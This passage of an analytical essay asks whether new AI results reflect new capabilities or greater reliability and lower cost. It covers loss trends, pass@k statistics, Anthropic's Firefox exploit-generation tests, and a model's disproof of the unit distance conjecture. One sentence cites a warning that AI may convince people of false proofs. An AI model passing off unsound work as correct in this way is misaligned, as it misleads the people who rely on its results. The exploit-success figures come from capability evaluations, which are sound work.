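N is the number of tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions. The loss is also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, reports it for OpenAI's models. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from this kind of prediction.

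Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 on one fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. According to the analysis, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. This means that the typical probability the newest model gave to the correct next token grew by about 2 percent a year before February 2026 and by about 17 percent a year afterward.

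No prompt, harness or larger number of attempts can produce that result, so of all the evidence for new capabilities, it is the hardest to attribute to elicitation. But the timing of the break makes it hard to use against Ma's retest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 came out after that, so the break separates it from the models of 2025 but not from the internal model that disproved the conjecture.

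People also disagree about what caused the break. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks it can largely be explained from public information. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research all at once. The break would then be a weaker sign of future progress, but the improvement in the new base models would be just as large. A more damaging worry, which Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and longer tokens are harder to predict. Without a correction, that could hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the break. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small.

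Even a real fall in loss does not necessarily bring a matching rise in what models can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers found no matching break in Epoch AI's index or in METR's own. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, so scores can improve while the loss barely moves. For example, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out.

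Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.5 also suggests that loss alone doesn't determine what a model can do. Mowshowitz notes that their losses are similar, yet Epoch AI scores them at about 138 and 159. If loss alone determined capability, GPT-4.5 would have been about as good at mathematics in February 2025 as GPT-5.5 was 14 months later.

### From an average to a single feat

Suppose an old model solves 40 of 100 tasks, and a new model solves the same 40 and 20 more. The average score has gone up by half, but if we pick one of the new model's 60 successes at random, there is a two in three chance that the old model could do that task too. Companies announce the results that surprise them, not a random sample, so the chance that the old model could already do the task in a famous demonstration should be lower than two in three. We can't work out how much lower from average scores.

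The more a score rises, the smaller the share of the newer model's successes that the older model can have matched. The best agent of October 2025 completed 2.5 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, so its successes could make up at most about 6 percent of those that Fable 5.2 completed. The older agent failed at the other 94 percent or so under the setup and budget it had. This is much better evidence of new capabilities than a rise of a few points on a general index, although it concerns freelance projects and not geometry.

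The way researchers build such indices also prevents them from showing that anything was impossible. For its combined mathematics score, Epoch AI assumes that model i answers question j correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One that is three units weaker succeeds about 5 percent of the time, and one that is ten units weaker about once in 22,000 attempts. The curve never reaches zero. A low score can tell us to expect a low success rate on a typical hard question, but the formula gives even the weakest model some chance at every question. It also treats ability as a single number, whereas a real model may be unusually good at the one kind of construction that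 a problem needs.

The index is too imprecise to distinguish the two models in the original dispute. The best score rises by 14 points a year, or a little over one point a month. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of about 162, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 159 to 165. If OpenAI's internal model was about a month ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro and followed the trend, its score would fall well inside that interval.

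The case for new capabilities is far stronger over longer periods. Understanding AI calls the disproof impressive but not a radical break from the earlier trajectory, in which language models went from struggling with arithmetic three years before to excelling at high school competitions only the previous year. A capability that develops gradually can still be new. Hoel himself accepts that some earlier model could never have disproved the conjecture, so the dispute is over how recent that model was. The failed searches make GPT-5 more likely than GPT-5.5 to have lacked the capability, but only if enough people seriously tried it.

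## The case that what changed is reliability and cost

Hoel and Brown could both be right about the unit distance conjecture. Suppose GPT-5.5 finds a disproof without a hint once in 500 attempts, while OpenAI's internal model finds one in half of its attempts. Then the older model could already do it, as Hoel suspects, but hardly anyone would have made 500 attempts, so the newer model still made a difference. On this middle position, the earlier model sometimes succeeded, and the later one succeeds often enough, cheaply enough or with little enough supervision for people to use it.

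### Three thresholds in twelve months

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes progress in roughly these terms. His first threshold, in November 2025, concerned coding agents, which let a model write, run and correct code by itself. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, was already nine months old, but Willison had not used it daily because he had to correct it so often that it didn't clearly save him time. With Claude Opus 4.5, the default result was generally right. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models improved its agent, Codex, in a similar way.

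The second threshold, which concerned supervision, came with Claude Fable 5 in June and July 2026. Willison calls a model "Fable class" if it can solve a problem by brute force once it has a goal and the necessary tools. In a recent example, he gave Opus 5.5, and then Fable 5.2, access to five microphones in a room full of boxes and located the source of an unexplained beep to within about 40 centimetres.

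The third threshold, in September and October, was in 3D modelling and game development. In August, Fable 5 had built Willison a game that looked right but played very poorly. Later he told Opus 5.5 to make a different game a lot more fun. The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. He hasn't decided whether Fable 5.2, from November, marks a fourth threshold.

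Writing about the first threshold in January, Willison (2026) said that models had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". Suppose, for example, that a programming job takes an hour by hand, and that instructing an agent and reviewing its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the programmer then does the job by hand. At a 45 percent success rate, a job takes 63 minutes on average with the agent, so the programmer is better off without it. At 55 percent, it takes 57 minutes, and the agent is worth using. An improvement of ten percentage points can therefore take the programmer from never using the agent to using it every day.

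These are one experienced user's impressions, and Willison gives no success rates. *November Inflection* (2026), a post on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, also places a turning point in the month of the first threshold, and particularly credits Opus 4.5 together with the Claude Code harness. The third threshold fits the middle position less well, because Fable 5's game was bad and the later one was better, which is a difference in quality rather than in how often a good game appeared. But Willison doesn't report giving Fable 5 the same instruction and the same 12 hours, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra work.

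### What a low success rate costs

Since k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and checking is free, the expected cost of a success is c / p. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses this ratio to compare models. The table assumes that an attempt costs $5.

| Success rate (p) | Attempts per success, on average | Attempts for a 95% chance of success | Average cost per success |
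|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | $10 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | $50 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | $500 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | $5,000 |

At low success rates, anyone who wants to be 95 percent sure of a success must budget about three times the average cost of getting one. They also have to commit the money without knowing the success rate, and if the rate is zero, they will spend it all without a success.

The price of the one attempt that worked is therefore a poor guide to what a discovery costs. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a search of the operating system OpenBSD that turned up a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50. But it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one to pay for. (The search also produced several dozen other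 findings, so it would be unfair to charge the whole sum to one flaw.)

The formula applies to a single task. For a benchmark, researchers calculate pass@k for each problem and average the results, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains. Two models with the same average success rate can score very differently when given repeated attempts. If one model solves every problem half the time, and another always solves half the problems and never the rest, both score 50 percent on a single attempt. With 20 attempts per problem, the first will almost certainly solve them all, while the second will still score 50 percent.

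Many users need a model to succeed every time. If a model has probability p of completing a task, its chance of succeeding in all k attempts is p^k, written pass^k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times.

| Model | One attempt | At least once in 20 | All 20 times |
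|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | – | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

Qwen, a much smaller model than Opus 5, looks capable of nearly everything in the test if one success per task is enough. It isn't far behind Opus 5 on single attempts either. But Opus 5 succeeds on all 20 attempts for more than four times as many tasks. A hotel needs that reliability because it can't run the same booking change 20 times and keep the best result. Each failed attempt may leave a wrong entry in its records. Someone looking for a disproof needs only one success, so pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, is the right measure there.

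### Why small improvements look like leaps

If one wrong step ruins the result, as in the earlier example of a 131-step proof, a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes a 30-step task 4 percent of the time (0.9^30). Raising the success rate per step to 99 percent raises the completion rate to 74 percent (0.99^30).

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
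|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Someone who tests only single steps would see success rise from 90 to 99 percent and call it a modest improvement. On the 30-step task, the same change turns a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds, which a tester may well call a new capability. At 100 steps, the 90 percent model would need more than 37,000 attempts per success on average, so testers would be unlikely to ever see it succeed.

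Real tasks allow more room for error than this, because a model can often go back and correct a mistake. Suppose a harness reliably detects failed steps and lets the model retry each one once. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time then fails a step only if it goes wrong twice, which happens 1 percent of the time. It completes the 30-step task 74 percent of the time, the same rate as the better model without retries. Adding such a harness to an old model could therefore make it look like a new generation.

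However, the check has to come at each step. With unlimited retries and a perfect check on every step, the 90 percent model needs about 33 steps to finish the task. If the only check comes at the end, the model has to restart after every failed attempt and needs about 700 steps. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the more general point that a verifier that can judge finished answers may not help in choosing between half-finished ones.

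### Repeated attempts need a checker

A model that succeeds once in 299 attempts is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. If the task is to write a proof in Lean, a computer checks every attempt, and a person need only make sure that the accepted proof is of the right statement. If the task is to find flaws in a program and the model returns written reports, an expert may have to read every one of them. The cost of a success then becomes

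(c + f × r) / p

where f is the share of attempts that produce something to review and r is the cost of one review. Even a quick look adds up. *HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a test of image-editing models, allows 20 seconds of a person's time per image at $50 an hour, which comes to about 28 cents an attempt.

A machine can check a bug report, as it can a proof, if the report comes with something to test. Carlini and colleagues had Opus 4.6 look for memory errors in the Firefox browser, where a standard tool detects whether an error has occurred. They sent Firefox's developers 112 reports, all of which were genuine.

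Many checkers make mistakes, and these matter more when the model is less reliable. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, only about 1 percent of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 1 percent of the time, about half are wrong, and if it is right 0.1 percent of the time, about 91 percent are. More attempts don't lower these percentages, because accepted right and wrong answers both grow in proportion to the number of attempts. So a test suite that works well enough for a new model may be useless for getting the same results from an old one.

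Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect on mathematics problems. Human experts judged 28 percent of answers to be wrong when the checker had accepted them within two attempts, and 49 percent when acceptance took between five and eight attempts. Two language models that reviewed the hardest group put the share at only 24 and 13 percent, so a review by another model would have missed many of the errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with a similar result. As attempts increase, the share of problems with at least one right answer keeps rising, but the share for which a vote or a scoring model selects the right answer levels off well below it.

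The security researcher Sean Heelan argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) that money can buy results in this way only if the model can search without human help and there is a fast, accurate and automatic way to check its results. It also helps greatly if the search can take place offline. An agent that manages a company's live systems can't safely try a thousand approaches, because one failed attempt could delete the customer database. For such work, an old model can't make up for a low success rate with more attempts.

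### The best of many noisy scores

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 16 benchmarks, running each model ten times on every question. They then calculated the score an oracle would get, where an oracle is a selector that already knows which models or answers are best. Choosing the best model for each question removed 54 percent of the errors made by each benchmark's top model. Choosing the best answer from ten runs of every model removed 82 percent. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the top model alone scored 35.8 percent, while the oracle with all the runs reached 77.5 percent.

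This is good evidence that existing models, taken together, produce many more right answers than their scores suggest, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used those answers, because the oracle is free and never wrong. Reaching 82 percent also meant running every model ten times, which raised the average cost of a question from 17 cents to $9.34, although Fowler and colleagues think a less crude method could do it for much less.

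They also correct for an error that affects retests. If 21 equally good models each answer a question correctly half the time, the luckiest will score about 79 percent on average after ten runs each. Someone who picks that model and reports its score will wrongly conclude that it is unusually good at that question. In the actual data, this mistake inflated the oracle's accuracy by 1.2 percent on average and by up to 8.7 percent. It distorted cost estimates by 37.5 percent on average, nearly always by making the chosen models look cheaper than they were.

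The same thing happens when many people retest many old models with many prompts and only the best result is widely shared. Rerunning the best combination of model and prompt, and counting only the new attempts, corrects for this.

### Two measured cases

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (May 2025) reports an experiment that comes close to a controlled comparison. He had found a security flaw in the Linux kernel by hand and wanted to know how often language models would find it. He gave each model about 3,300 lines of relevant code, told it what type of flaw to look for, and ran it 100 times.

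| Model | Runs that found the flaw, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8 |

Heelan concludes that o3 is two to three times better than Sonnet 3.7 on this test, but the numbers are too small to be sure, since two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in five. Sonnet 3.5's zero successes in 100 runs don't show that it lacked the ability. A model with a 1 percent success rate would fail all 100 runs 37 percent of the time, and even a 3 percent rate is only just ruled out at the usual 95 percent level.

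The setup mattered at least as much as the choice of model. When Heelan gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code instead, it found the flaw in one of 100 runs. In the other reports from those runs, he found a similar, previously unknown flaw.

Heelan could score the first test easily because he knew the answer. A user who didn't would have had to sort eight true reports from 28 false ones. (He also counts 66 runs that found nothing, but that makes 102 in total, so one of the figures must be slightly off.) If an expert takes an hour to assess each report, every real discovery takes four and a half hours of reading, however cheap the model is. With the larger body of code, Heelan estimates the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. Even so, he writes that there had been hints of this ability since GPT-4, but that with o3 the chance of a correct result had become high enough to be worth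 an expert's time.

Anthropic's tests on Firefox show a much larger change. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred times to turn flaws the model had found in the browser into exploits, or working attacks. The model succeeded twice, and the attempts cost about $4,000. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 exploits in the same kind of test and got part of the way another 29 times. The exploits worked only in a test version without some of the browser's main defences, so neither model had broken into Firefox as people use it.

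According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the formal version of the test had 250 trials, which gives Mythos a success rate of 72 percent. Two successes in 250 would be 0.8 percent, so the rate rose about ninetyfold. Because that estimate depends on only two successes, the true increase could be anywhere from 25-fold to several hundredfold.

Opus 4.6 cost about $2,000 per working exploit. If Mythos had cost the same per attempt, about $16 in each of 250 trials, each exploit would have cost about $22, or about $110 at five times that price per attempt. A program could check each result automatically, so these figures need almost nothing added for human labour. This is a clear example of the middle position, because Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice, while Mythos does so most of the time.

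### A finding or a choice of words

One could say that Mythos has the same capability as Opus 4.6 but is ninety times more reliable, or that it has a new capability. These descriptions may seem to differ only in wording, since both are consistent with the same success rates, costs and number of attempts. As discussed with the definitions of capability, no fact about the models determines how high a success rate has to be before it counts. More data therefore won't resolve a disagreement about whether the capability is "the same" between people who already agree on every number.

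But "the same capability, more reliable" can also be a claim about why the older model fails, and that claim can be false. Two models might each complete a 30-step task about once in 800 attempts for different reasons. The first gets each step right 80 percent of the time. The second never makes a mistake on the first 29 steps but almost always fails at the last one. If a harness checks each step and allows one retry, the first model's success rate rises to 29 percent, while the second's only doubles, to about one in 400. It makes sense to say that the first model had the capability but was unreliable. The second lacked a skill, so a successor that has it can do something new.

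The claim also predicts that the older model, given enough attempts, will succeed on the same range of tasks as the newer one. Researchers therefore compare base and trained models by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, as well as by single attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* points out that the two measures can move in opposite directions, so a model can become more reliable on single attempts yet solve fewer problems when given many attempts at each.

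The Firefox results are mixed evidence for this second reading. Almost all of Mythos's 181 exploits relied on the same two bugs, so they mostly show it solving two problems repeatedly. When Anthropic removed those bugs and reran the test, Mythos still did better than the earlier models. Across the tests, Mythos could use four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and unreliably. For that bug, it is fair to say that Mythos has the same capability and is more reliable, but Opus 4.6 has no recorded success with the other three for Mythos to improve on.

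A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after Anthropic removed the two most promising bugs. From a few transcripts, Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had identified those bugs as the best candidates and focused on them, but couldn't turn them into exploits. With them gone, it explored the others and got further. So part of its low score came from which bugs it worked on, and a better prompt might have fixed that without any new skill.

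Opus 4.6 may also have a small chance of success on the three bugs it never exploited. Ruling out a success rate as low as one in a thousand would take about 3,000 consecutive failures on each bug. At $16 an attempt, that would cost about $48,000 per bug.

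## The unit distance disproof and what a hint contributes

The two disproofs of the unit distance conjecture are harder to compare than the results of the Firefox tests, in which Anthropic gave its models the same task in the same setup. OpenAI's internal model had only the problem to work from, while GPT-5.5 had some help from Xiao Ma. Comparing the two models therefore requires judging how much that help contributed, which depends on what makes the disproof hard to find.

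### The conjecture and its counterexample

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. Erdős saw that a finer grid gives more, because points can then also be one unit apart diagonally. In an example from Understanding AI, a grid with a spacing of 1/5 gives each point 12 neighbours at distance one instead of four, because 25 equals both 0² + 5² and 3² + 4². A spacing of 1/√65 gives each point 16, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

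For large n, the best grid of this kind has about n^(1 + C/log log n) unit distances, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, with an upper bound of n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) stands for a term that tends to zero. The best proven upper bound, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984 and is far higher.

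OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n, n points can be arranged to have at least n^(1 + δ) unit distances. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. This value is small, but it stays fixed as n grows, while the extra term in Erdős's exponent shrinks.

The gain comes from the way numbers factor. The grid point a steps across and b steps up can be written as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes factor in this system, for example 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives a point at distance √65 from the origin, and different choices give different points, such as (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Each additional prime doubles the number of choices and so the number of neighbours. But each new prime is larger, and the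 grid has to grow with it, so Erdős's count grows only slightly faster than n.

The new construction keeps the primes fixed and changes the number system. In systems richer than the one behind the square grid, a single ordinary prime can split into a great many factors, so the choices multiply without larger primes. Such a system forms a grid in a space of many dimensions, which the construction then projects onto the plane. If f measures the number of dimensions, the number of points grows roughly like A^f and the number of neighbours per point like B^f, where A and B are fixed. The second number is then a fixed power of the first, with

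δ = log B / log A

This helps only if B is greater than 1, which requires number systems that grow without their points becoming too sparse. Alon and colleagues trace the existence of such systems to 1964 work by Golod and Shafarevich.

The new patterns have more unit distances than square grids only at enormous sizes, so a person or a model that tried small cases would have seen evidence for Erdős's conjecture. Understanding AI built a pattern of this general kind with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid with 1,296 points has 7,632.

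### OpenAI's measurements

The internal model produced the mathematics "in one shot", according to Alon and colleagues, and people then used Codex to improve the exposition. The phrase describes the attempt that worked and gives no success rate. The success rate of about half at the highest level of test-time compute comes from runs OpenAI made after checking the proof.

OpenAI says the resulting chart shows the success rate of "our models", in the plural, but neither Understanding AI nor Rybin (2026), in *On LLM Math Capabilities*, gives a figure from it for any earlier model. A curve on the same axes for GPT-5.5 without a hint would be more informative than any argument about Ma's transcript.

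Rybin uses the chart to compare one long attempt with many short ones and finds that longer reasoning makes better use of the same compute. Suppose a model succeeds half the time with its full budget. Eight independent runs with an eighth of the budget each would have the same chance of at least one success only if each run succeeded 8.3 percent of the time. If short runs succeed less often than that, a tester who gives an old model many quick attempts may miss a disproof that one long attempt would have found.

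Rybin also estimates what the disproof cost. OpenAI published about 120 pages of summarised reasoning. Rybin guesses that the full reasoning was 20 times as long, which makes at most two million tokens. That would cost up to $100 at the highest raw computing price he knows of, or $540 at the price of GPT-5.5 Pro. The estimate leaves out failed attempts and the other problems on OpenAI's list, but it suggests that an outsider who knew which problem to pick could have afforded a serious try.

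### What Ma told the model

Ma used GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not published how it works, but Rybin thinks it runs between 5 and 100 copies of the ordinary model in parallel and combines their ideas. If so, each attempt a user sees combines many attempts by the ordinary model.

Hoel writes in The Intrinsic Perspective that Ma helped the model by telling it that someone had already found a disproof, asking it for a few profound ideas, and then asking it to expand one of them. The model came up with the ideas and worked out the mathematics.

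OpenAI released GPT-5.5 four weeks before announcing the disproof, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the proof in training. Hoel does not say whether the model could search the web, where the proof was available by then, or how many conversations Ma started. If the first one worked, the success rate with these hints is probably at least 5 percent, because a lower rate would produce a first-try success less than once in twenty times. If Ma needed 50 conversations, the rate could easily be 2 percent.

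There is independent evidence that GPT-5.5 Pro could do serious mathematics without knowing that an answer existed. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026), published on May 8, twelve days before OpenAI's announcement, reports that the model produced PhD-level research in about an hour with no serious mathematical input from Gowers. Noam Brown responded to Ma's retest by pointing to the new model's better "intelligence curve", but he also credits the older model with the ability. According to *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, Web Directions' summary of an interview with him, Brown gives GPT-5.5 as an example of unexplored latent capability because it can disprove the conjecture with enough scaffolding and compute. It is unclear from the summary whether that scaffolding includes a hint.

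In the remarks by Alon and colleagues, Thomas Bloom lists four things a mathematician would have needed to find the counterexample. The table shows where each came from in the two successful cases.

| What the discoverer needed | OpenAI's internal model | GPT-5.5 Pro with Ma |
|---|---|---|
| Serious time spent on the problem | OpenAI put it on a list | Ma chose it |
| A serious attempt to disprove the conjecture | The model | Ma's first hint |
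| Willingness to explore other number systems | The model | The model suggested ideas and Ma picked one |
| Enough knowledge of class field theory, the relevant part of number theory | The model | The model |

### Putting a number on the hints

Without a hint, a model has to decide to attempt a refutation and then has to find one. Its success rate is therefore

p = a × s

where a is the share of runs that seriously attempt a refutation, and s is the share of those attempts that succeed. Nobody has published either number for GPT-5.5. The following table uses invented ones.

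| Runs that attempt a refutation (a) | Success rate of those (s) | Rate without a hint (p) | Chance of a success in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.6% | 45% |
| 20% | 5% | 1% | 63% |
| 20% | 30% | 6% | 99.8% |

In the second row, if a hint makes every run attempt a refutation, the success rate rises from 0.6 percent to 30 percent. A tester then needs about three runs per success instead of about 167, even though the model and its mathematical skill are the same. If a hundred people had each tried GPT-5.5 once without a hint during its first four weeks, there would have been a 55 percent chance that none of them got a disproof.

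But a user could have gotten most of that improvement without knowing the answer, by telling the model to prove the conjecture in half the runs and disprove it in the other half. The average success rate would then have been 15 percent, 25 times the rate with no instruction. If this is roughly how GPT-5.5 behaves, it could have disproved the conjecture before May 20 with a very simple harness.

In his contribution to the remarks, Timothy Gowers proposes measuring hints in bits. He suggests judging a proof's difficulty by the shortest sequence of bits that would let an expert reconstruct it. An expert who lacks a hint of k bits can try all 2^k possibilities, so each bit saves at most a factor of two in work. "Look for a counterexample" might take a single bit. Gowers adds that it should count for more, because he and most others thought a counterexample so unlikely that the hint would have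 changed their view of the whole problem. In the invented example, the hint has the effect of 5.6 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 50), although a user could replace it by trying two options.

A person's choice among the model's ideas is also fairly cheap to replace. Hoel suggests telling the model to pursue each idea to the end in turn. If it offers five ideas and only one can work, this costs at most five times as much. Trying all five ideas in both directions would take ten runs instead of one, or $5,400 instead of $540 at Rybin's higher price. The person's choice would contribute more if most lists contained no good idea and Ma had kept asking until one appeared. A mathematician who had seen OpenAI's proof would have recognised the right idea at once.

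The hardest part of a hint to replace is the assurance that a disproof exists. Jacob Tsimerman was looking in the right direction without that assurance. At another mathematician's suggestion, he had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems. He considered systems with more and more dimensions, which the solution uses, but found the idea "very scary". Such attempts take a lot of time and often fail, and he stopped. Knowing that a disproof existed would have given him a good reason to continue.

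A model might similarly attempt a refutation, run into difficult calculations and decide that the conjecture is probably true. Telling it that someone has found a disproof could therefore raise s as well as a. A user working through a list of open problems can't honestly say this, though a harness could attach the claim to every problem. When a conjecture is true, the model would then waste its effort or produce a convincing but false disproof, and someone would have to find the error. Melanie Matchett Wood warns in the same collection that AI will often find it easier to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one.

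The internal model succeeds about half the time without a hint, so by the same formula it must attempt a refutation in at least half of its runs and succeed in at least half of those attempts. If GPT-5.5 had the rates in the second row of the table, the internal model would attempt a refutation 25 to 50 times as often, but each attempt would be only 1.7 to 3.3 times as likely to succeed. Most of the improvement would then come from attempting a refutation more often.

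Arul Shankar, who read the internal model's reasoning, offers some support for this. He found that most of it went into trying to construct a counterexample, and he suggests this reflects some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try unpopular approaches and a predisposition towards constructions. However, he read the reasoning from a successful run, which was bound to have spent time on counterexamples, so his reading doesn't show whether the half that failed did the same.

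The model may be good at judging when to distrust a famous conjecture, which is a valuable mathematical skill, or it may simply try to refute every conjecture. The second approach would have worked just as well on this problem, but it would waste effort on conjectures that are true. Running both models on a mix of true and false conjectures, without saying which are which, would distinguish the two explanations.

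### What the hints left out

Gowers imagines a question sheet that would guide an expert to the disproof. One hint is to look for a counterexample, and the next is to take the best known construction and generalise it. The hint after that, which Sawin suggested to him, is to try number systems of increasing degree (more and more dimensions) while keeping the size of the prime factors bounded. Sawin thought that even with this hint, the rest would probably not be a mere exercise.

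Going by Hoel's description, Ma gave the model only the first of these hints outright. The choice of which idea to expand may have partly supplied the second. The model still had to find the third and complete the argument.

Sawin explains why that step is difficult. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to fix one richer number system and take more and more points from it. This gives the same bound as Erdős's, whichever system one chooses. So a mathematician who tries this sees no improvement and has no reason to think that a sequence of systems would do better. A model that only tried variations and checked for progress would have no sign of improvement to guide it either.

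Ma's result is only one reported success, but it is stronger evidence about GPT-5.5 than the phrase "a small hint" suggests. Telling a weak model that a disproof exists would not help it much, because the model would still have to know about class field theory and combine the pieces correctly.

Wood makes a similar claim about people. She believes the experts who wrote the remarks would have found a counterexample if they had come together a month earlier to look for one and had spent as long on it as they later spent on the AI's proof. If she is right, mathematicians also had a latent capability, which went unused because nobody had a reason to assemble these experts. Her claim can't be tested now because they have all seen the answer. But GPT-5.5's parameters have not changed since then, so anyone with access to that version can still run the unhinted test on it with web search turned off.

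### Which results earlier models could have reached

Gowers observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026) that the most famous problems language models had solved were almost all settled by examples or counterexamples. Models could also prove difficult theorems, but the strongest of these mostly didn't match the strongest counterexamples. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* says a counterexample needs only "a single object, and permission to keep guessing until you have it". If that were always true, an older model could make up for less skill with more guesses.

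Gowers doubts that the distinction is so simple. He compares Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes, with Gluskin's 1981 result that some geometric spaces are very far apart by a certain measure. The two have almost the same logical form: there is some constant such that, for every n, certain objects exist. But mathematicians regard the first as a theorem and the second as an example, so the form of a statement can't explain what models are good at.

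Gowers thinks the explanation lies in how one finds the solution. Models can draw on a great deal of mathematics and keep going after many failed attempts, so they do well when the best method is to try lots of fairly standard ideas until one works. They do less well when the possibilities branch too often to try them all, and success depends on sensing early which branches are hopeless. Gowers calls this sense a "nose", and in his experience GPT-5.6 Pro did not quite have it. The model would often report that it had reduced a problem to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five such reductions had brought no obvious progress.

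A hypothetical example shows why this matters for earlier models. Suppose a solution requires a series of choices, each with ten plausible options, only one of which works. An older model picks at random, while a newer one can rule out eight of the wrong options.

| Choices in a row | Possible paths for the older model | Possible paths for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 4 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 |
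| 8 | 100 million | 256 |

The older model can catch up by making 25 times as many attempts when there are two choices, but with eight it would need about 390,000 times as many, which is more than any realistic budget allows. So the results that earlier models could most likely have produced are those that required few surprising steps and relied on ideas already in the literature.

The unit distance disproof fits this description fairly well. Gowers guesses that its hint sequence is short. He thinks an expert would have needed a much longer one for Guth and Katz's proof about the related problem of distinct distances, because that proof used several surprising ideas. In his August post he writes that experts are often amazed by AI solutions at first, and then decide that a suitable expert could have found the solution quite easily with the right small hint. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told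 Scientific American that he expects more supposedly hard problems to turn out to have easy solutions, since a problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on it.

Tsimerman says it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious, and that this construction would be intimidating to carry out even for someone who knew the plan. A short hint sequence makes it more plausible that an earlier model could have found the proof, but only retesting that model can show that it could.

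Counterexamples also differ in how easy they are to check. A computer can test one that consists of a single formula, but the unit distance counterexample is an infinite family of arrangements, so someone has to check the proof that they have enough unit distances. A user who didn't know the answer would also have had to find the errors in any claimed proofs that Erdős was right.

### Retests of later results

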